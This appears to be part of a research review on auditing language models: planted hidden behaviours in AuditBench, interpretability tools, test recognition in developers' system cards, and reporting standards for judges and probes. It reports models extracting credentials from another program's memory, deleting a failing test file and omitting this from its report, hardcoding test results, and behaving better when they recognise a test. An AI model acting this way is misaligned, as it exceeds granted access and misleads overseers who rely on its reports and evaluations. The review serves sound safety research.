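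*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) measured how easily a model's citations can be changed. Qwen2.5 7B answered questions from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from a sentence in the answer into a passage the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the model switched its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of sentences. In one example, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker but now cited a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still available.

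They also show why such tests need an unaltered control. In another version, they added the words to passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model cited these passages 100% of the time before the change, because of how they chose the passages, and 79% to 90% of the time after it. Without the earlier rate for comparison, the later one would look alarming.

In Yoo's experiment, reviewers did not score the reports written from the passage alone, so the study can't show whether relevant internal evidence improves a report over no extra evidence. Reports written with relevant internal evidence scored higher for correctness than those written with irrelevant internal evidence (4.60 compared with 3.63), but that gap could come entirely from the irrelevant evidence making reports worse.

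The packages also differed in size, averaging 3.3 entries for surface evidence, 19.7 for internal evidence and 23.0 for both. Larger packages were associated with more misuse (a correlation of 0.455) but not with more usefulness, so a fair test of combining the two kinds of evidence would cap the number of entries. Both models are small by current standards, and Yoo tested only one auditor. A stronger auditor might notice that the evidence doesn't fit the passage.

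### Auditing the model itself

In Yoo's task, Gemma's internals are at best indirect evidence, because the question is what a policy requires. A model's internals are more directly relevant when the question is about the model itself. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to study such questions. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety.

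Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training models on either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning, which trains only on good responses, or KTO, which also uses confessions as examples to avoid. The four combinations for each of the 14 behaviours make 56 models. The second stage matters because, according to their summary of the project, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts without it.

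The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is auditing, and in most conditions it gets one extra tool. At the end it makes ten predictions, and a language model judges whether any matches the planted behaviour. The judge has a reference answer because the researchers know what they planted. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations.

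The best tools did not use internals:

| Tools available to the agent | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, user message sampling has it write what a user might say, and prefilling gives it the start of its own reply. In the automated versions, another model writes many varied prompts and returns the results in bulk. The three tools gave no improvement over chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

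Internal tools helped mainly on the easiest models, those trained on documents and then fine-tuned not to confess. On these models, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% across five internal tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained with KTO, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with internal tools. The most useful tools were activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a form of steering that pushes the model towards confessing. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit overall.

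A low average can hide cases where a tool helps. On an easy model, the agent found scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. Sparse autoencoder features about AI governance led it to ask about specific policies, and it found the behaviour in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the automated prompting tools.

### Why a good tool may not help the agent

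Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a model made ten predictions from a tool's output, given in a single prompt, without investigating further. In another, a judge that knew the planted behaviour checked whether individual outputs pointed to it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

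Sometimes the agent did not use the tool. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without automation. In other cases the tool distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. As a result, it scored 11 points lower on the easiest models than it did with chat alone.

The agent also struggled to turn evidence into a hypothesis. One model hardcoded the expected test results when it could not solve a programming problem. The sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming and its input and output formats, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A judge that already knows the answer can see why such a feature is relevant, so a test using that judge can overstate the tool's value to an auditor who doesn't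 know the answer.

### Planted behaviours and natural ones

The results for internal tools may be too favourable because the behaviours were planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same behaviours in small models using seven training methods, adjusting the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often. Internal tools still found the behaviours much more easily with some methods than with others. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool's score can therefore depend on side effects of the training.

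Planting a behaviour does not always work well either. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3 14B, and only 7 clearly showed their intended behaviour. Among other requirements, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it.

Whether internal tools add anything also depends on how much the model reveals when asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to follow hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. Some learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, methods that measure how strongly each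 input affects the decision improved predictions by 3 to 5 points, but sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function's output in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether edits like this renaming would change a model's behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with one of three interpretability tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. Results were similar when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the auditors, so a stronger auditor may not be enough to make these tools useful.

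The tools' output changed Opus's predictions, but the cases where it helped were offset by cases where it misled. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often shows up as an unexpected active concept, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. A natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, and the tools rarely show that this caused the behaviour. One tool describes activations in words, and its descriptions explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

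### Two roles for internal evidence

In Yoo's task, internal evidence can at most direct an auditor to a sentence worth rereading. A feature in Gemma doesn't determine what a law requires, and the auditor can settle that question by reading the passage. Internal evidence is more useful in AuditBench, where a feature can suggest what to ask the model, and the model's replies can then support or undermine the auditor's suspicion.

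The two studies also measure the value of internal evidence differently. A citation in one of Yoo's reports doesn't show whether the evidence affected the finding. AuditBench compares the agent's success with and without each tool, so it can show whether access to the tool helped. A shuffled control, which gives the agent features from a different model, would still be useful. If those features raised the success rate as much as the audited model's own, the gain would come from prompting the agent to ask more varied questions rather than from what the features reveal about the audited model.

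Leads are harder to evaluate when no behaviour can confirm them. Developers already use interpretability tools to check whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for such uses, because the tools did not help even on questions that a simple prompt change could answer.

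## How AI developers' system cards combine graded behaviour with internal readings

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model. It usually covers how the model behaves in situations that encourage harm, with a language model judging much of that behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, added a study of the model's internals. Anthropic believed this was the first such audit of a leading model before release, and several of its later cards include similar studies. These cards show how the two kinds of evidence work together on large commercial models, but they are one developer's accounts of its own products.

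Anthropic has used internal readings mainly to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A low rate of misbehaviour is less reassuring if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean record

In Anthropic's automated audit of Sonnet 4.5, a model based on Claude Opus 4.1 used about 400 scenario descriptions to act out situations with Sonnet 4.5, such as one in which a user slowly reveals that they are making illegal drugs. Claude Opus 4.1 then graded the transcripts for misaligned behaviour, deception and other problems, and researchers checked some of the grades by hand. On the main measure of misaligned behaviour, Sonnet 4.5 improved on Sonnet 4 by more than 50%.

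However, in about 13% of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because it suspected a test or a trick. This happened even after Anthropic had added a filter, which used another copy of Opus 4.1 to reject unrealistic messages before they reached the model. The filter reduced signs of test recognition by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%.

The problem was worse in 100 artificial scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting files that would incriminate it. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing misaligned in any of them, but in more than 80 it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Discarding those cases would leave fewer than 20, and it wouldn't remove cases where the model recognised the test but didn't write that it had.

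### Suppressing test recognition

To check whether Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests without saying so, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. Features related to fake or fictional content were among those whose activity increased most between the two versions on tests of misbehaviour. For the 100 artificial scenarios, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the features could not have been responding to the model's remarks about testing.

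They then tested whether these internal signals affected behaviour. They chose 14 directions in the hidden states, made up of ten features and four differences between paired prompts. In one pair, for example, the first prompt described an AI undergoing testing and the second an AI talking with a user. The researchers pushed the hidden states away from one direction at a time, at every token, and reran the tests:

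| Test | Responses mentioning a test | Misaligned actions, normal | Misaligned actions, direction suppressed | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | about 11% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction derived from the pair about testing, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

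Suppressing ten random features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the increase. But this control matched only the strength used for the ten chosen features. Anthropic scaled the four prompt-based directions differently, including the one in the file-deletion example, so those directions had no matching control.

The 9% is also the highest of 14 results, so chance probably inflated it. With only 100 prompts, it is too close to Sonnet 4's 11% to show a real difference. The research-sabotage test is much better evidence that Sonnet 4.5 had improved. If anything, these comparisons understate Sonnet 4.5's improvement, because the researchers did not suppress test recognition in Sonnet 4, which may also behave better when it recognises a test.

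Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. But it could not rule out that some of the directions it suppressed mixed test recognition with something about ethics. It also chose how strongly to suppress them by trial and error, and suppressing them may have damaged the model's reasoning. In the file-deletion example, the model skipped the deliberation that usually comes before such an action.

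A suppression experiment also doesn't show how much a feature affects behaviour when nobody suppresses it. To study this, the researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the activity of four features predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance.

Even a clear effect would have two possible interpretations. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's system card for that model, which reports that suppressing the model's recognition of tests modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would also do so with real users. thezvi comments that this should not be hard to test. One way would be to look for the same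 internal signal in real attempts at misuse. If the signal were as common there as in tests, the second interpretation would be more likely.

### Descriptions of Claude Mythos Preview's hidden states

Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger audit of about 1,150 scenarios, each run twice. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 with fewer safeguards was both investigator and judge in one run, and Mythos Preview investigated and judged itself in the other.

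Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself. There was no measure on which it did significantly worse than an earlier model in one set of runs and significantly better in the other. This check would miss a bias that both Claude judges share, and it can't isolate the effect of the judge because the investigator and the judge changed together. A separate comparison, on an earlier version of the model, used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top on safety there too.

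Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe another model's hidden state in words, to look for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so. The researchers removed transcripts in which the scenario mentioned testing. They applied the verbalizer to the hidden state just before each reply and checked the descriptions for phrases such as "safety evaluation". They found no sign of test recognition in 83.0% of replies, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and recognition in 7.6%. In most of the 7.6%, the model did not mention a test in its output.

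The card's summary gives a much higher figure, 29% of transcripts. This seems to be the share of conversations with at least one such reply, since 71.3% of conversations had none. Most full investigations, which can contain dozens of conversations, had at least one such reply, partly because some ended with an open discussion of the test. The rate rises with the size of the unit because larger units contain more replies. If 7% of replies were flagged at random, a conversation with five replies would have a 30% chance of containing a flag. The 29% therefore can't be compared with another model's rate per reply.

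As a control, the researchers applied the verbalizer to 465 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding. Seven of about 2,700 replies (0.3%) showed signs that the model thought it was being tested.

The developers also built a linear probe for test recognition from paired prompts, but its scores were noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. The card presents four examples that both methods flagged and treats the agreement as extra support. However, some agreement would occur by chance. The examples were in the top 5% of probe scores, and the verbalizer flagged up to 7.6% of replies, so two unrelated methods would both flag up to about 0.4% of replies (0.05 × 0.076), which is many replies in an audit this large. The overall rate of agreement between the methods would be more informative than the examples.

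Suppression had similar effects in an early version of Mythos Preview to those in Sonnet 4.5. It reduced written mentions of testing and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with suppression, the model showed misaligned behaviour less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. The random controls matched the directions under study more closely this time because they also came from paired prompts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

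### A feature that reduced misbehaviour in both directions

Anthropic also studied what happens inside a model when it oversteps its instructions. In one session, a user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit a signed code change. The model lacked the credentials to sign it. After the user insisted, it searched the system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from another program's memory.

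A feature labelled as unsafe and risky code was active during the session. The researchers reran the session with the feature at different strengths, and a language model judged whether the search continued. Weakening the feature reduced the search, as one might expect, and the model worked on the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the search, and the model often called the task unsafe and refused.

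Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more common and a larger one made it less common. These experiments are good evidence that the feature affects behaviour, but its activity alone doesn't show whether misbehaviour is becoming more or less likely, and an auditor who saw only its label could easily get this wrong.

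### How the two kinds of evidence can share errors

Under Anthropic's methods, graded behaviour and internal readings can share errors in several ways, so they may not be fully independent evidence. This is an inference from the methods, and the system card for Mythos Preview does not estimate how large the effect is.

One way to combine graded behaviour with internal readings is to use the grades to choose which transcripts to examine. To study destructive actions, the researchers started with transcripts that contained them, then found features related to rule-breaking and concealment. Such a feature is evidence of misbehaviour only if it is active less often in similar but harmless transcripts. The study would leave out any misbehaviour that the judge missed.

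In its work on emotion-related directions, Anthropic compared the steps before destructive actions with the steps before harmless pauses to think, in otherwise similar transcripts.

They also tried the reverse order during training, selecting transcripts in which a worrying feature was unusually active, regardless of the behaviour. This can find problems that a judge of behaviour would miss. But a Claude-based system then grouped the transcripts, and people reviewed only the most worrying groups, so a model still influenced which cases they saw.

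Related models can also share errors. Anthropic trained the verbalizer from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and both judges in the main audit were Claude models. If these models all tend to interpret any dramatic conversation as a test, they will agree for that reason.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains why such descriptions are hard to verify. One copy of a model describes a hidden state in words, and another is trained to rebuild it from the description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction, because nobody can check directly whether they are true. A description could therefore score well and still mislead a reader. For example, if tests and hostile users produce similar hidden states, "safety evaluation" could help reconstruct both, even though it would be wrong when the user is really hostile.

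The coding transcripts show that the verbalizer doesn't describe every conversation as a test, but ordinary coding rarely resembles the audit's scenarios. Anthropic accepts that false signs of test recognition could be more common in high-stakes use. In one of its four examples, a simulated user seemed to be suicidal, and the verbalizer described the conversation as a safety test. Real conversations of this kind would be a useful control. If the verbalizer also described those as tests, it might be making a mistake, or, much more seriously, the model might be treating real people in crisis as tests.

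The same team also interprets both kinds of evidence. In one training task, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. When its fix broke another test, the model deleted that test's file and did not mention the deletion in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for being graded. Anthropic trusted the descriptions and suggested that the autoencoder was too limited to have learned the feature.

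That may be right, but elsewhere in the card Anthropic treats agreement between the two tools as support. A second tool adds less evidence than it seems to if its agreement supports an interpretation but its disagreement doesn't weaken it. The descriptions may also have reflected the task's instructions, where the model was told that most of the reward came from passing the tests. Anthropic did not test whether these apparent thoughts about a grader affected the model's behaviour.

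Evidence from outside the company is therefore valuable, even when it doesn't use internals. External testers asked an early version of Mythos Preview to distinguish real transcripts from reproductions made with testing software, and it was right 78% of the time. They found no unprompted attempts to sabotage safety research, but urged caution about this result because the model could probably recognise their tests without writing that it had. This evidence supports Anthropic's concern without relying on the verbalizer. However, a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

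### What an internal reading can change

In these cards, internal readings are most useful for deciding how far to trust a behavioural score. Suppose a judge finds misbehaviour in 10 of 1,000 test conversations, and a verbalizer finds signs of test recognition in 290 of the others. All 10 cases then fall in the remaining 710 conversations, a rate of 1.4%. If the model would have misbehaved at that rate in the 290 without recognising the test, the overall rate would be 1.4% instead of 1.0%. If it would have misbehaved in all 290, the overall rate would be 30%.

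The readings alone can't show where the true value falls in this range, but other evidence can narrow it. For Mythos Preview, suppression increased misaligned behaviour only moderately. Behavioural scores also didn't obviously differ in the scenarios with the most unwritten test recognition. Anthropic concluded that test recognition was rare enough for its audit to remain informative. This seems reasonable, although such evidence can't exclude rare, serious misbehaviour.

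Withholding a score is sometimes the right response when a model may have recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison. The model had often written that it was in a test, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised the test when it didn't write so. Anthropic therefore did not trust a score of zero, which would have looked excellent, to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

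Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, mentions testing in its written output significantly more than earlier models did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes significant rates of test recognition and of reasoning about being graded, some of it unwritten. Reasoning about being graded increased during training and was less common in deployment. The card reports its measurements of test recognition in a section on the reliability of the assessment, separate from the behavioural scores. This placement is sensible because more test recognition makes the scores harder to interpret without making the model's behaviour better or worse.

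Knowing whether a model recognises a test also doesn't help with situations that the tests leave out. Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic ran a 24-hour review that included an audit with test recognition suppressed. The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic saw only later, while monitoring internal use. One reason was that the automated investigator had trouble simulating the very long sessions in which such behaviour occurred.

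## What a report should say about each signal

Developers largely decide for themselves how much to report about a judge or an internal reading. Several recent standards for evaluation reports cover judges fairly well, but they contain little on internal signals and almost nothing on errors that two signals share.

### What existing standards require

The model card, which dates from 2019, describes a trained model, while newer standards cover the evaluations themselves. Of these, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed on judges. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents, and lists 28 criteria, each with a minimum and a standard for full credit. If a language model grades the answers, the report must name that model, describe its instructions and state "whether the automated grader was validated against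 human graders or another auto-grader". Full credit also requires a measure of agreement.

A developer that validated nothing can still get full credit for that last criterion by briefly explaining why. This makes sense for a standard that rates only the quality of reporting, but a reader could mistake a high STREAM score for evidence that the judge works. The sample text for this criterion reports a correlation of about 0.8 between an auto-grader and three experts on 192 responses, but a grader that marked every response too generously could have the same correlation. None of the criteria covers internal signals or shared errors, although shared errors matter a great deal when the only check on an auto-grader is another auto-grader.

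The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, in January 2026. Its three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. None of these parts is specifically about internal signals or dependence, but the draft's recommendation that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), would help with dependence. If a report gave the reference label, verdict and probe score for every answer, readers could count the shared errors themselves. The Princeton researchers object that the draft leaves out the simplest confidence signal, asking the model how sure it is.

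In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises nine countries and the EU, published *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators that builds on the NIST draft. The guide recommends that judges' outputs be "validated against human judgements on a representative sample" and that evaluators log those outputs. It also suggests using several judges and computing their agreement. Agreement is a weak check on its own, since Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. On internal signals, the guide notes only that measuring whether a model recognizes a test without saying so is still an open research problem.

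*Eval Factsheets* (2025) is a questionnaire with five headings: context, scope, structure, method and alignment. One of its three worked examples is MT-Bench, which uses a language model as the judge, so the format can describe evaluations with model judges. No heading is specific to internal signals or dependence, but the paper invites others to write extensions for their own fields, which could include a record for internal signals.

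In the EU, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have legal duties to evaluate and document them. A code of practice offers a voluntary way to meet these duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that a company following the code complies with the law. The European Commission (2025) places the extra documentation duties for these models under Measure 10.1 of the code's safety chapter. The International Network summarises an appendix to that chapter as requiring evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". Roughly, the result must reflect what the test was meant to measure, hold outside the test and be repeatable. These criteria would apply to a judge or a probe if a safety conclusion relied on it, but they don't mention judges, probes or dependence.

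A developer could therefore meet all the requirements quoted here and still report a probe's score next to a judge's grade without saying that both came from the same model.

### A record for each signal

A short record for each signal would fill this gap. It should start with the question the signal answers, because two scores can look alike and mean different things. Even careful authors can blur this difference. Gulati and Wunder compare their probe with p(Yes), a much stronger baseline than the judge's written verdict. But their conclusion says the probe improves on "verbalized self-judgment", which most readers would take to mean the written verdict.

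The record should name the exact model that produced the signal, along with its version, numerical precision and prompt. Gulati and Wunder's software stops if the model, prompt or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) differs from the one used for the recorded verdict. Without this check, a small change could shift the token positions and attach the wrong hidden state to an answer. Gulati and Wunder also recomputed every p(Yes) and compared it with the stored value, which revealed an out-of-date file that all their version checks had missed.

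The report should next give the source of the labels, including the rule for matching answers. On MATH, Gulati and Wunder's rule treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, so it can mark a right answer wrong. The Princeton University researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, that made agents look overconfident when they confidently solved a task but were marked wrong. On a subset without the known errors, almost every agent's confidence predicted its success better. The report should also say whether a judge supplied the labels, since a probe trained on a judge's labels can't independently confirm that judge.

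Error rates should describe the cutoff or review budget that the team will use. A single agreement rate can be very misleading when most answers are right. Gemma solved 1,239 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, so a judge that always answered Yes would agree with the answer key 93.9% of the time. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a judge like this as "perfectly reliable and entirely invalid", because its verdicts are consistent but detect nothing. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) recommends correcting agreement for chance by default. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

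kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The judge that always answers Yes has a kappa of 0. The judge in the 1,000-answer example agrees with the reference labels on 84% of answers. Chance agreement is 0.72 × 0.70 + 0.28 × 0.30 = 0.588, so its kappa is (0.84 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588) = 0.61. Kappa doesn't show whether the judge is too generous or too strict, so the record should also include the false-pass and false-rejection rates.

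A report should give an interval for each rate and say what variation the interval covers. Gulati and Wunder held the generated answers and the trained probe fixed, so their intervals cover variation across test answers but not variation from training. When only the random starting weights changed, the AUROC of a single network had a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.014.

The record should also list the data and settings the team used to test the signal. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) argues that agreement with people on a small sample gives limited assurance about how a judge will handle new formatting, paraphrases or longer answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, some judges' rankings changed by up to 14 places between benchmarks. Two judges in commercial use scored above 0.95 for consistency when asked again but still had a severe position bias, so a test of consistency can't replace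 a test of position bias.

Another field lists what the signal shares with any other signal in the report, such as a model, a prompt or training labels. If the team has answers labelled right or wrong, it should also report joint results, such as how many wrong answers both signals pass. If the team hasn't measured the overlap, it should say so, because readers may otherwise assume the signals are independent.

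Before seeing the results, the team should assign the signal one of four roles: grade, selection for review, audit or none. STREAM gives impartiality as a reason for setting score thresholds in advance, and a similar reason applies here. The team also needs a rule for disagreements between the judge and the internal signal. STREAM asks how human graders resolve their disagreements but has no equivalent for this case. Without a rule, a team can count every agreement as support and explain away every disagreement.

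Finally, the record should state what the signal does not show and which changes require a new test. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) criticises the NIST draft for treating evaluation as a one-time activity, with no guidance on when to repeat it. Gulati and Wunder say their own score needs a new test after any change to the model, the data or the way the model generates and judges answers. The record should also require a new test after training the model on the signal, since Zhou's judge became almost useless as a measure of accuracy after two rounds of such training.

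### A judge and a probe side by side

The table below shows two completed records for a hypothetical team that uses Gemma 3 12B to solve problems like those in GSM8K. People can check 5% of the answers. The results come from Gulati and Wunder, but the team would choose the roles and the rule for disagreements. The intervals for recall use the Wilson method, which works better than the usual formula when there are few errors.

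| Field | Judge's p(Yes) | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | How strongly does Gemma favour Yes when asked whether its own answer is correct? | Do Gemma's activations before its verdict look more like those for right or wrong training answers? |
| Model and checkpoint | Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned, 16-bit weights; output only | Same model, weights and prompt; 32 attention heads at the last token of the prompt |
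| Source of labels | None for fitting; answer key for testing | Answer key for both; 7,466 training answers, about 425 of them wrong |
| Errors at a 5% budget | Finds 21 of 80 errors, or 26% (18% to 37%); also selects 45 right answers | Finds 39 of 80 errors, or 49% (38% to 60%); also selects 27 right answers |
| Data and settings tested | 1,319 GSM8K test problems; one reply each, up to 2,048 tokens | Same |
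| Shared with the other signal | Model, answers and judging prompt; overlap in errors not reported | Same |
| Role | Backup for selecting answers to review | Selection for review |
| If the signals disagree | The probe's ranking decides which answers people check, and people decide the grade | Same |
| Does not show | The probability that an answer is right | The probability that an answer is right, or whether the probe reads the truth or Gemma's opinion |
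| Test again after | A change in the model, precision, prompt, reply limit or type of problem; training on the score | Same, or retraining the probe |

The probe's lead in recall is more certain than it looks from the two separate intervals, which nearly touch. Both signals scored the same answers, so comparing them directly is more precise. Gulati and Wunder's interval for the fall in the unreviewed error rate is 0.80 to 1.92 points, which corresponds to 10 to 24 more errors found with the probe.

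The missing overlap count matters if the team wants to use both signals. If reviewers check every answer that either signal selects, they will catch only the 39 errors that the probe finds if those include all 21 that p(Yes) finds, and 60 if the two signals have no errors in common. The recall figures are consistent with both totals, but Gulati and Wunder have released their predictions for individual answers, so anyone can count the overlap.

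If the task changed to competition problems, the team should change the probe's recorded role to "none" until they test it again, because probes trained on GSM8K did worse than p(Yes) on MATH. In the meantime, they could use p(Yes) to select answers.

### Rewriting misleading claims

Many people will read only a sentence or two about a signal, and some will base decisions on it. The Box Commons notes that insurers and other non-technical readers already use evaluation results. The following three sentences would mislead them.

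The sentence "The model was 92% confident" could refer to p(Yes), a probe score, confidence that the model stated in words, or agreement among repeated answers. None of these is necessarily a 92% chance of being right. Gulati and Wunder note that their probe's scores are not probabilities, partly because they repeated wrong answers in training to balance the two classes, which shifts the scores. There may also be too little data to check calibration at 0.92. For Gemma on GSM8K, only 49 of the 1,319 values of p(Yes) lie between 0.02 and 0.98, far too few to show how often answers with a score near 0.92 are right. It would be better to write, "When asked whether its own answer was correct, Gemma gave Yes 92% of the combined probability of Yes and No. We do not know how often answers with this score are right."

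"Interpretability confirmed the grade" sounds like an independent check of the answer. For the partly dependent probe in the earlier example, an accurate version would be: "A probe on the judge's hidden states also passed the answer. In our labelled sample, 87.5% of the answers the judge passed were right. Of the answers that both passed, 90.5% were right." This lets the reader see that the probe adds only three percentage points.

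A report should identify the tool behind each signal and compare the result with normal use. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's evidence supports this statement: "In 29% of conversations, a tool that describes hidden states in words produced at least one description suggesting that the model recognised a test. Such descriptions appeared before 7.6% of replies in the audit and 0.3% of replies in ordinary coding sessions." This is narrower than "The model knew it was being tested in 29% of conversations", which a writer could easily conclude from Anthropic's summary figure. Mentioning the tool lets readers know that the result involves a second model's interpretation.

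Whether a claim is adequate also depends on how readers will use it. The Princeton researchers recommend stating whether people will supervise the system, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for an agent that works alone. Similarly, a probe that finds half of the errors is useful if the alternative finds only a quarter, but it would be a poor basis for releasing answers that nobody else will check.

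### What these records would cost

Filling in ten fields per signal would be a lot of work for a system card with dozens of tests. McCaslin and colleagues were also concerned about the burden on developers' safety teams, but when they wrote sample answers for STREAM, a few sentences were often enough. STREAM relaxes one of its criteria when a report discloses that a test did not contribute much to the safety assessment. Similarly, a signal with no role could be recorded in one line. If several tests use the same judge in the same way, the report could describe the judge once and give only the error rates for each test.

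Readers can help decide which parts of a report to shorten. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combined a review of 52 papers with interviews of 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, in part to learn which details the interviewees could not work without. For a judge and a probe, the most important details are probably the labels, error rates and shared inputs, because readers cannot infer them from the scores.

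A detailed record can also disclose test material. A judge's prompt may contain the reference answer, and if a developer publishes the prompt, later models may train on that answer. For hazardous details, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave them out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body. The same approach would work for test material. Results for individual answers are easier to release, because readers can count shared errors without seeing the questions or answers. They need only an ID number, the reference label, the verdict and the probe score for each answer.

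Outsiders' lack of access to internals is harder to solve. They can rerun a publicly available judge if they have the prompt and the answers, but rerunning a probe requires the model's hidden states, which developers of closed models rarely share. Published scores would let outsiders recompute the probe's error rates and its overlap with the judge, but they would have to trust that the scores came from the stated model and layer. An independent body with access could rerun the probe on a random sample of answers and check that the scores match. Without such a check, it is reasonable to trust a closed model's probe less than its reported error rates suggest.
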